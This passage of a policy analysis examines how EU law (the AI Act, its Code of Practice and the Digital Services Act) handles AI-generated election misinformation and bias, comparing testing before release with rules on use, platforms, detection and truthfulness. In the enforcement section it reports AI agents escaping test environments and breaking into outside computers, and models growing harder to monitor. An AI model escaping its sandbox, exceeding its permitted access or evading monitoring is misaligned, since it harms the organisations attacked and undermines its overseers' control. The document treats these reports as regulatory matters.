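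The deadlines for reporting serious incidents follow a similar order of priorities. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has 15 days for the last group, which includes serious harm to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A misinformation campaign that kept voters at home might not count as a serious incident, but if it did, it would fall into this last group.

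### How the Code's drafts changed

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, listed six risks that providers would have had to assess. One was large-scale persuasion and manipulation, which expressly included disinformation and misinformation, with election interference as an example. Another was large-scale illegal discrimination.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to the current four risks. Manipulation was still on it, but discrimination and broader risks to fundamental rights and democracy had moved to a second list, which providers were to consider when choosing what else to assess.

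That month, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to object that the draft made it voluntary to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They had meant these duties to be binding. In their view, a code of practice was meant to spell out the law, and its drafters had no authority to narrow the law.

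The definition of systemic risk in Article 3 partly supports both sides. As the members pointed out, it includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. But it also limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and even a weak model can give a biased answer. The practical argument for a short list was that providers can test for a few well-described dangers in depth, whereas a long list encourages them to write a paragraph of reassurance on each. The argument against it is that companies decide what to add, and they rarely volunteer to run extra tests that could delay a release.

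The final Code of July 2025 moved partly towards the members' position. It kept the four compulsory risks but made the rules for identifying others stricter. Providers must now list risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using a set of examples that includes false content, non-discrimination and democratic processes. A provider can still conclude that false content is not a systemic risk of its model, but it must consider the question and describe in its report to the AI Office how it reached the answer. The word "misinformation" did not return to the compulsory list and appears only among the sources of risk.

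### The high-risk route

The Act sets separate duties for AI systems with a high-risk purpose, whatever the size of the underlying model. Unlike the Code, these duties explicitly cover bias. Under Article 10, the provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data should also be representative of the people on whom the system will be used. As in the Commission's proposal, the provider must complete the conformity assessment before release.

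Annex III, the list of high-risk purposes, includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or the way people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's leafleting routes. A chatbot that a party commissions to win over undecided voters would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to check the data for bias before voters used it.

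A general chatbot usually falls outside the entry, as it would have under the Commission's proposal, because the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents determine its intended purpose. OpenAI does not market ChatGPT as a means of influencing elections, so ChatGPT stays outside the entry even if many people ask it how to vote. A town hall's chatbot that tells residents where and when to vote probably falls outside it too, since its purpose is to inform them. The result is odd for the voter in Leipzig, because the Act applies its strictest data rules to a system meant to persuade her but not to one that tells her the election date.

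Someone who turns a general model into a system for influencing an election can become its provider under the Act and take on all these duties. A campaign consultancy may comply because it has a business to protect, but someone running a covert scheme is already breaking the law and will not file a conformity assessment.

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the rules for stand-alone systems such as those in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. Certain deployers of Annex III systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is still collecting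 comments on a template for that assessment. The French presidential election, due in spring 2027, will take place before any of these duties apply.

In the meantime, the AI Act covers election text through its duties on the largest models and its marking and disclosure rules. The Digital Services Act also applies once the text reaches a large platform.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to take corrective measures, as 高 explains. It can also restrict a model's access to the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million.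 The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Members of the public can now send complaints to the AI Office, which has separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. The Leipzig voter could complain, but her complaint would have to be about a provider's failure to meet its duties, and one wrong date is weak evidence of that.

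The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler, and providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A provider that does not answer a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

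In the autumn, the follow-up focused mainly on cybersecurity. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

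On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

These cases may settle how early the duties begin. The Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during tests, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can act on a bad assessment once a provider releases the model, but has much less power over how the company handles the model before then, which would weaken a duty meant to govern what happens before release.

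The AI Office also has few staff to check what providers report. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit and 200 for the team implementing the Act as a whole. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. A report on manipulation would be especially hard to verify because the provider chooses the scenarios, tests and tiers.

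None of the requests that the Commission or the press has described concerns manipulation, misinformation or bias. The full lists of questions are not public, and those on Article 55 may have covered harmful manipulation, because every signatory must assess that risk. The questions about monitoring are the most relevant, since a provider can use monitoring to spot bulk requests for comments. But officials have presented the Commission's requests as being about stolen models and escaped agents, and the Commission has not yet publicly asked any provider to show how it tested a model for election falsehoods.

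## The case for testing before release

People who campaign for testing before release rarely mention election falsehoods. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" of the most capable models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cites AI systems that had bypassed test safeguards and entered real-world computers without permission. It does not mention misinformation or fairness. Germany signed it, although it had joined France in opposing binding rules for foundation models in 2023. France, the United States, China and the United Kingdom had not signed when the statement came out, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

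The open letter to the European Council of November 2026 raises similar concerns. In Uuk's summary, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, pointed to models with dangerous cyberattack abilities and to AI systems that had attacked European computers. They want the Commission to follow up its requests for information by evaluating the models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market.

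Two publications from 2023 discuss text in more detail. In April, while Parliament was still writing its amendments, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues' *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), a brief against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 signatories. They wanted rules for every model that others can adapt to many tasks, including routine ones such as predicting health risks from hospital data, because they considered such models already harmful.

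In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for duties on a much smaller group of models, those that could threaten public safety. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They listed highly persuasive, individually tailored disinformation as a dangerous capability, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks. They discussed licences like those for new medicines but thought these could be excessive for the models of 2023. The Act's duty to test is closer to their approach than to the AI Now brief's, since it covers only the most capable models.

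### What the provider knows

A provider can inspect its training data, see which topics and languages its tests missed, and change the model. Gebru and colleagues pointed out that most businesses and people who use the model can do none of this. They therefore criticized the Council's opt-out, which would have let a provider escape its duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices, which seldom tell people how companies use their data. In their view, a disclaimer would leave responsibility with the businesses least able to check for problems.

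There is a good case for testing models for error before release. A provider can ask thousands of election questions and check whether the model invents a date or admits that it does not know. A town hall that builds a chatbot on the model can try a few dozen questions, but it cannot retrain the model if the answers are bad. Anderljung and colleagues list invented answers among the things an assessment could look for.

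However, a provider can have full access to a model and still not know what it will do. Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test for everything a model might be good at. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says a company has to give a model to a million people before it discovers some of the model's abilities. Years after GPT-3 appeared, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that providers should test before release and then repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months.

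The provider's advantage is also a reason for outsiders to check its work. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement by the EU's scientific and ethics advisers, recommends that Europe build up its ability to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. The Code's chairs complained in their 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit of technical experts.

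The provider's knowledge is less useful against misuse. A modern model can write a short comment in the voice of a worried grandmother, but whether the comment does harm depends on how someone uses it. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". Their example is copywriting, which can help a company with its internal communications or a propagandist with spreading disinformation. The provider can learn more from the pattern of requests, but only after release.

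### Fixing the model instead of each product

According to Gebru and colleagues, the risks inherent in a general-purpose model "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", meaning in the products that other companies build on it. If 500 town halls run chatbots on the same model, the provider can train it once to stop guessing at dates, and all 500 chatbots improve when they switch to the new version. Otherwise each town hall has to find and work around the problem itself. Anderljung and colleagues add that such repairs make it easier for small companies to build products with confidence.

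Gebru and colleagues warned that if the law applied only to finished products, model providers could profit from those products without taking any responsibility for them. They expected companies to respond by selling models for other firms to offer under their own brands.

The claim about the application layer is too strong for some model errors. A provider that finishes a model in spring cannot teach it the date of an election that a government calls in autumn. The town hall can connect its chatbot to the official election calendar, which would probably help the Leipzig voter more than retraining. Repairing the model works best for general faults, such as answering confidently without any basis, because they affect questions that no town hall would think to test.

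A change made to a model to prevent misuse also affects every product built on it, including those of customers with good reasons for unusual requests. Anderljung and colleagues use the term "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" to describe how nearly every attempt to stop bad uses hinders good ones. A model can broadly refuse to give instructions for making a nerve agent because few honest people need them, but refusing to write short, natural-sounding messages about an election would hinder many people with legitimate uses for them.

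The operator can also choose a model that nobody has repaired. Anderljung and colleagues based their proposal on the assumption that only a few organisations can afford to develop the models that matter. If millions of people could do so, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate use and protect against dangerous uses. Models that can write fake comments fit that second case fairly well. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting Meta's language model LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Their model, Alpaca, was less capable than ChatGPT, but two-sentence comments hardly require all of ChatGPT's abilities.

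### Bias that passes into every product

The argument for fairness tests starts with the training data. If the data contain little Slovak, or if most of the text about a minority is contemptuous, the model learns that imbalance and passes it on to every product built on it. Gebru and colleagues cite models that produce hate speech against women and against sexual, racial and religious minorities, and models that reinforce narrow worldviews found in their data. They argue that these harms will persist however other companies adapt the model, and that adapting it can make the results unfair in unexpected ways.

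Unequal treatment is also hard for users and the companies that serve them to notice. A Slovak voter who gets a wrong date cannot tell that German voters get fewer wrong answers, and a company that serves only Slovak customers has no other group to compare its results with. The provider serves both groups and can compare them. For model error, this may be a better reason to place a duty on the provider than its access to the training data, which alone would not reveal the gap.

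Gebru and colleagues overstate the case when they claim that such harms can be addressed "only" in the general-purpose model itself. A company using the model can train it further on better Slovak text or supply it with reliable facts, although the company often cannot see the cause or extent of the fault it is correcting.

In the brief, Gebru and colleagues also wanted rigorous checks before release, but they saw no settled standard for evaluating these models, which makes such checks harder to require. A facial-recognition model can score well overall and much worse on women and racial minorities, so an average can conceal the problem that a fairness test should find. They wanted tests for bias to cover many protected characteristics and to vary with the country and the use. They feared that writing a few benchmarks into law would produce a "superficial checkbox exercise", so they preferred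 to leave the methods open and let researchers and civil society help set them. Leaving the methods open is sensible while the science is young, but it gives providers a good deal of freedom until somebody settles the details.

Biased training data matter much less for misuse, because the operator decides what the comments say, but they still matter for refusals. If a provider has trained its model to decline fake election comments mainly in German, the model may still write them in Slovak, which leaves Slovak voters less protected. The operator has an incentive to look for that gap, so the provider needs to find it before the operator does.

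### Releases that nobody can undo

In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to LLaMA's trained parameters. Within a week people had posted the files on several websites, against Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues use this case to show how quickly a provider can lose control. They compare the careful release of a powerful model to how security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has had time to fix it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement also recommends stronger testing for "difficult-to-reverse deployments".

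A recital in the Code supports acting early by citing the precautionary principle, under which authorities need not wait for full scientific proof before addressing a serious possible harm. In the text on the Future of Life Institute's site, signatories accept that the principle matters most where poor or missing data prevent a complete assessment. They also agree that, when identifying risks, they will consider how quickly people are adopting models and where research is heading.

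The more people use a model, the more people its errors can mislead. If 50,000 voters ask a chatbot about polling day and 2% get a wrong date, it misleads 1,000 people; with 5 million voters, it misleads 100,000 (all these figures are invented). The provider of an online chatbot can correct the model after release, perhaps within hours, but the correction doesn't help anyone who has already missed the election. This is a reason for precautionary testing before each campaign as well as before release, since a model released two years earlier may be answering questions about a new election.

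The closest precedent for misuse among the cases Anderljung and colleagues collected is StyleGAN, an image generator that produces realistic photographs of people who do not exist. The chip company NVIDIA made it freely available in February 2019, and fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces came to light later that year. NVIDIA could not have taken the software back from the people running those accounts.

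The same reason does not necessarily justify holding back a provider's next text model. Testing before an irreversible release is most valuable when the model would give people an ability they did not have before. Once anyone can download a model that writes good enough comments, delaying a better one takes nothing away from someone running a misinformation campaign.

### Competition and the people who bear the harm

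A provider that spends about four weeks on testing, the Code's example, could lose its lead over a rival. According to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk, Brussels has been warning that fierce competition pushes powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing. A legal duty to test removes the disadvantage of being careful, provided that it binds all the main competitors. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the duty to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, so that a company gains little by moving its headquarters.

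Competition rewards accuracy to some extent, because customers dislike wrong answers. But they notice some errors more than others. A programmer finds out quickly that code does not run, while a voter given the wrong polling date may find out too late. A provider under commercial pressure will probably work harder to fix the coding errors, especially if the voter speaks a language with few paying customers.

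The market does even less to prevent misuse, because the operator is satisfied with the model and the people deceived by the comments are not customers. Some providers will refuse the operator's requests because they want to protect their reputation or because their staff care about elections, but no buyer will switch to a competitor because someone else can use the model to write convincing comments in Slovak.

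The campaign group WeMove Europe argues in its petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) that companies profit from AI while the public bears the harm: "They rake in billions, we live with the consequences." The petition calls for a temporary pause on dangerous AI and would have companies prove that their most powerful systems are safe before they build or release them.

The complaint exactly fits the readers of fake comments, who did not choose the model and do not know that a machine wrote them. The Leipzig voter chose her chatbot but could not judge its accuracy beforehand, so her claim resembles that of someone who buys a faulty appliance. Product law has long protected such buyers by placing duties on the manufacturer. The readers of fake comments also have a strong claim to protection, but their lack of choice does not show that the provider should be the one to protect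 them. The operator who planned the deception is more directly to blame, and the platform that carries the comments is better placed to see them arriving together.

### From cyberattacks to comments

If a model writes a program that can break into a hospital's computers, that single output is dangerous, and testers can confirm this by running it against a copy of the hospital's system. They cannot run a similar test on a comment such as "My neighbour says we vote next Sunday now." A real person might write it by mistake, and the harm comes from 10,000 versions that secretly share a source.

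A test that examines one reply at a time will therefore miss most of what makes the comments harmful. Testers would have to imitate the whole scheme, with a script, several accounts and thousands of requests, and see whether the provider's monitoring detects it. Anderljung and colleagues allow for such testing when they recommend identity checks on customers and close monitoring for models with some severe risks, and say that developers should rigorously assess how reliable these safeguards are. The volume of requests also gives the provider more chances to catch misuse than it would have with weapons. One successful answer about a nerve agent may be enough to cause a disaster, whereas the operator has to keep coming back for more comments. The provider loses this advantage if the operator runs a model at home.

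The comparison with weapons also depends on what a new model adds. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm above what people could already do. A new model that writes better short comments probably would not meet that standard, even though disinformation is on their list. A model that could hold thousands of separate conversations, learn what worries each voter and steer them towards staying at home might qualify. They also considered that future models might spread disinformation on their own through channels that people trust, such as traditional media. Testers could compare abilities like these with those of earlier models, and a provider that found a large jump before release could still keep the model off the market.

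## The case for acting on use and distribution instead

Some researchers conclude that the law should focus on what people do with generated text and on the platforms that spread it, because honest and deceptive users can make the same request. A campaign volunteer might ask a chatbot for a friendly paragraph on why a new tram line will raise rents. The operator of a fake-comment scheme might ask for the same paragraph in the same words and post it under 200 invented names. A provider that trains the model to refuse the operator also trains it to refuse the volunteer.

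### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. One of their main examples is phishing, or sending emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. A phishing email may only mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. The harmful part is in the document, which the model never receives. A provider could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including ordinary marketing emails.

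A further difficulty is that disinformation need not contain false sentences. A propagandist could have a model summarise real news stories accurately and then add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media did about 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false content. A model with access to the official calendar could check a false claim that polling day has moved. But "someone was attacked outside my polling station last year" may be true of one street and still keep people on many other streets from voting.

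Narayanan and Kapoor think red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, cannot settle whether people can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes". They would instead use it as an early warning of new abilities, such as a bot that can keep up a persuasive political conversation for a long time, so that others can prepare.

They also want outsiders to lead this work. Developers have a reason to check whether their models give out dangerous information, because they can train the model to stop and avoid bad press. But a developer that builds a working propaganda scheme with its own model may learn only that it is about to release something it cannot fix, so it is better off not looking. This is a serious objection to the Code of Practice, which lets providers write their own manipulation scenarios, although the Code also requires outside evaluators, which partly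 answers the objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers use the text. Email scanners already catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and platforms can detect and label bot accounts. Companies that host models can also review their customers' past activity. An analyst who reads several hundred requests from one account has much more evidence than a filter that judges each request alone, and can compare the requests with a campaign that has already appeared on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, including an open-weight one, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This requirement is unlikely to work on people who run a model at home, because they would have to report themselves.

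Their claim is narrower than their title suggests. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias. They also set aside harm to people who rely on a model's wrong answers, but say that studying models makes sense in such cases. They mention an investigation that found high error rates in most models' answers about an election. Their argument therefore gives no reason to stop testing models for the kind of mistake that misled the Leipzig voter.

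Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The operator's original order supports this reply. A provider can't tell what a paragraph about rents is for, but it can infer a good deal from a request for 10,000 comments in different voices, all claiming that polling day has moved. Few honest people need to make such a request, so the provider can train its model to decline it with little effect on other users. If the operator then asks for the comments one at a time, under an innocent pretext, the provider has to look at the account as a whole.

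Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay with Rishi Bommasani. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence. Resilience to false polling dates could mean an election office that posts the correct date to every household, or a local newspaper that can correct a rumour the same day. Both work equally well whether the false date came from a model, a hired writer or a mistaken neighbour.

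Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society while developers collect the profits. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear part of that cost, but saw no legal tool for making them do so. Supporters of testing before release could fairly answer that requiring providers to test their models is one way to make them pay for at least some of it.

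### Splitting the duties

While the AI Act was still under negotiation, the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) proposed in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that developers of all large generative models should have to check their training data, particularly for bias. Full risk management would apply only when someone used a model for a high-risk purpose. For disinformation and other misuse, the proposal borrowed content-moderation duties from the Digital Services Act. Hacker (2023) presented it to a committee of the German parliament in May 2023, in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*.

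Hacker, Engel and Mauer placed the data duties on developers because they considered some risks too important to leave to whichever company later uses the model. Gebru and colleagues gave much the same reason. But the data duties, like the data rule in Parliament's Article 28b, would not have required developers to compare the finished model's answers across languages.

They explained the rule on risk management with an analogy from product law. A screw must meet aerospace standards if it is sold for a spacecraft, but not if it is sold in a DIY shop. A developer that had to assess a general model for every high-risk purpose would have to imagine how employers, schools and police forces might use it and invent remedies for each case, even though many of those uses would never exist. Hacker thought Parliament's Article 28b repeated the mistake, because it tied risk assessment to the model and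 so in effect treated every foundation model as high-risk.

He also feared that only rich companies could afford to comply, which would concentrate the market further. That worry applies less to the final Act, whose testing duty covers only a handful of providers. Hypothetical uses are still difficult to assess. The Code has providers write a few scenarios, which makes the work manageable but leaves out whatever the provider did not think of.

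Hacker called disinformation, manipulation and harmful speech one of the biggest challenges that large models pose, although he considered misuse the exception. Under the proposal, any user could report harmful output to the developer. "Trusted flaggers", who might be private individuals, campaign groups or volunteer programmers, would register with an authority. They would try different prompts, search the internet for ways around a model's safeguards, and send the developer the prompt and the result. The developer's engineers would have to handle these reports before others, by changing the model or blocking the output. Models with a very large number of users would also undergo audits.

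This amounts to adversarial testing by outsiders that continues while the model is in use. A Slovak volunteer might well find a weakness that a company's staff in California had missed. But the system would do little about the paragraph on the tram line, because a flagger reading it would find nothing wrong. Reports about a model's output lack the same context that tests before release do.

### OpenAI's change of approach to persuasion

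OpenAI made a similar move from testing to rules on use. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set out how the company would test models for four severe dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. The company rated each risk from low to critical and undertook not to release a model that still scored above medium with safeguards in place. In 2024 it found that GPT-4o's text narrowly reached medium for persuasion.

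The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework no longer tracked persuasion. OpenAI would instead rely on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations of misuse, which also produced its reports on influence operations. The usage policies it published in October 2025 prohibited customers from using its services for campaigning, lobbying, election interference or discouraging people from voting.

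The company's instructions for its models were looser. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec let a model write general persuasive political content, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate their political views. A model following those instructions could write the paragraph about the tram line. If the volunteer used it in an election campaign, she would break the usage policies, and OpenAI would have to discover this from her account or the published text. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well, since the company does not expect the model to guess who is asking.

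The drawback is that persuasion can no longer stop a release under OpenAI's own framework. In 2023 a high enough score would have blocked one, whereas a usage policy takes effect only once customers have the model. Three months after the change, the Code of Practice listed harmful manipulation among the risks that must be assessed. Because OpenAI signed the Code, it must assess this risk before releasing a model in Europe, even though its own framework had left it to usage policies.

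### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must look at least once a year for systemic risks in their design, functioning and use. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning here than in the AI Act. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) summarises the risks as including illegal content and harm to human rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, health and minors. Services must also consider whether fake or automated use adds to these risks.

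The operator's comments fit this description closely because they are an automated attempt to use fake accounts to affect an election. They would fit it whether a model or a room full of students wrote them. The description also doesn't require the risk to be specific to the most capable models, whereas the AI Act does.

Article 35 requires the service to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds. It could change how its recommender system ranks new accounts, for example, or put more Slovak speakers on its moderation team before an election. The Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

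Article 34 also requires a service to assess the risks before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them. If a platform plans a button that lets users write replies with a language model, it has to consider what the button will do among its users, alongside its recommender system and the fake accounts on the platform. The model's provider usually cannot test that combination because it does not run the platform.

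Tsirtsis and colleagues found a case in which the combination mattered. On X (formerly Twitter), the "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to give background on other people's posts. They reproduced the feature from instructions published by X's sister company xAI, and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. A second model sorted the 1,170 statements Grok produced by stance. Of the statements about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Of those about pro-life posts, most supported the post and only 4% opposed it.

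Tsirtsis and colleagues then removed X's four guidelines to Grok one at a time. Without the one telling it to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", Grok no longer showed a statistically significant tendency to echo pro-life posts more often or to contradict pro-choice ones more often. A fairness test of the model without X's instructions would have missed a slant that came from one sentence in them. The experiment covers only abortion and measures slant, which can arise from true statements, but it is good evidence for testing the feature as well as the model. They doubt that current law would prevent such bias, and argue that both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act fall short.

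### The Grok investigation

The most prominent test of the duty to assess new functions involved images made with Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X asked Grok to undress or sexualise photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which also spread on the platform. The Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether X sent it a risk assessment before introducing functions with a critical impact.

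Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She reads the companies' legal and technical links as making Grok either part of X's service or a related system, and argues that X should have included it either way. She urges the Commission to make clear that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please.

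The investigation had still produced no decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025, but for separate breaches of the Act, including a use of blue checkmarks that regulators considered deceptive. X is contesting that fine at the EU's General Court, and in September the American government applied to support the company, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

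These images were plainly illegal, so the case should be easier than one about political comments. Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect the Act to do about disinformation if the Commission cannot secure consequences here. The case also weakens the argument for moving duties from model providers to platforms. Under both laws, a company first describes its own risks and officials check the description later. A company that leaves out an inconvenient risk may face no penalty for a year or more.

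### ChatGPT as a search engine

Hacker told the German parliament in 2023 that the Digital Services Act did not directly cover AI systems, because their developers create content rather than host other people's. He called this a dangerous loophole. The European Commission partly closed it on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to elections. The duties should therefore apply in time for the French presidential election.

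The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, and it is unclear whether the duties apply to them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. The Act covers ChatGPT's answer if it looks up the Leipzig voter's polling date on the web, but may not cover an answer from training alone, which is riskier when the date was set after training ended.

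OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. A university team could request the records it needs to compare errors about elections in German and Slovak, without relying on the company's choice of tests. This could help the voter more than the AI Act does, because the duty falls on the service she uses directly.

The two laws also overlap. A recital of the AI Act states that when a designated platform or search engine contains a general-purpose model, authorities should presume that the provider has met the corresponding AI Act duties through its assessment under the Digital Services Act. This presumption does not apply if significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. For elections, assessing the service could therefore partly replace assessing the model.

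### Private messages and late removal

Hacker, Engel and Mauer acknowledge that the platform rules do not reach private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. If the operator sends the false polling date to neighbourhood chat groups, where people trust one another more than strangers on X, no platform has to assess the risk. The same is true of the comment section of a small local news site. Lawmakers could extend the duties to private messages only by having companies examine them, which many people would consider worse than the comments. A safeguard in the model works wherever the text ends up, as long as the operator uses that model.

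Hacker, Engel and Mauer also noted that action after publication comes late. A platform that removes a false claim about vaccines after three days may still prevent most of its potential audience from seeing it. But if the operator posts the false polling date on Saturday evening and moderators remove it on Monday, the election is already over by then. Investigators usually recognise a network of fake accounts by what the accounts do together, so they can act only after the network has been active for a while.

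Platforms can, however, act before the comments appear. They can make it harder to register accounts in bulk, limit how often new accounts post, and keep unfamiliar accounts out of recommendations in the week before a vote. Article 35 allows for all of these measures, and none requires anyone to read a comment or decide whether it is true. But they also slow down honest newcomers, such as a residents' group that forms a few days before a local referendum.

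## The case for making generated text detectable or accurate

Platforms would have less reason to slow down every new account if they could tell which comments a machine had written. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, would require companies to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting a model's output before releasing the model to the public. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, instead proposed a legal duty on providers to make their models more truthful. A detector is useful for text that people encounter away from the chatbot that wrote it, such as the operator's comments, while a duty of truth would help people like the Leipzig voter, who know they are asking a machine.

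Both proposals avoid a problem with testing for misuse, which is that testers have to work out what a user intends. Testers can check whether a detector recognises a generated text, or whether a model gives the right polling date, without knowing why a user asked for it.

### A detector as a condition of release

Knott and colleagues start from how people judge what they read. A moderator at a social media company wants to know whether a comment belongs to a larger campaign, and a patient wants to know how carefully a doctor has checked a letter of advice. Knott and colleagues compare their rule to food labelling, where buyers' needs sometimes justify making the producer disclose information, even though buyers have no general right to know everything about a product.

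Laws that require publishers to label AI-generated text rely on the publishers' honesty. Knott and colleagues wanted readers to be able to check for themselves whether a text was AI-generated. They placed the duty on the company that builds the model because a detector is reliable only if the company builds something into the generator to support it. Tools that analyse only the finished text look for patterns that distinguish machine writing from human writing, and these patterns fade as models improve.

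One option is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the choice of words. Another is a private log of everything the model writes, which a detector can search the way plagiarism software searches published essays. Knott and colleagues thought a log would work better on paraphrased text, but it means the company keeps copies of its customers' text. They wanted the law to require a reliable detector but not to specify the method.

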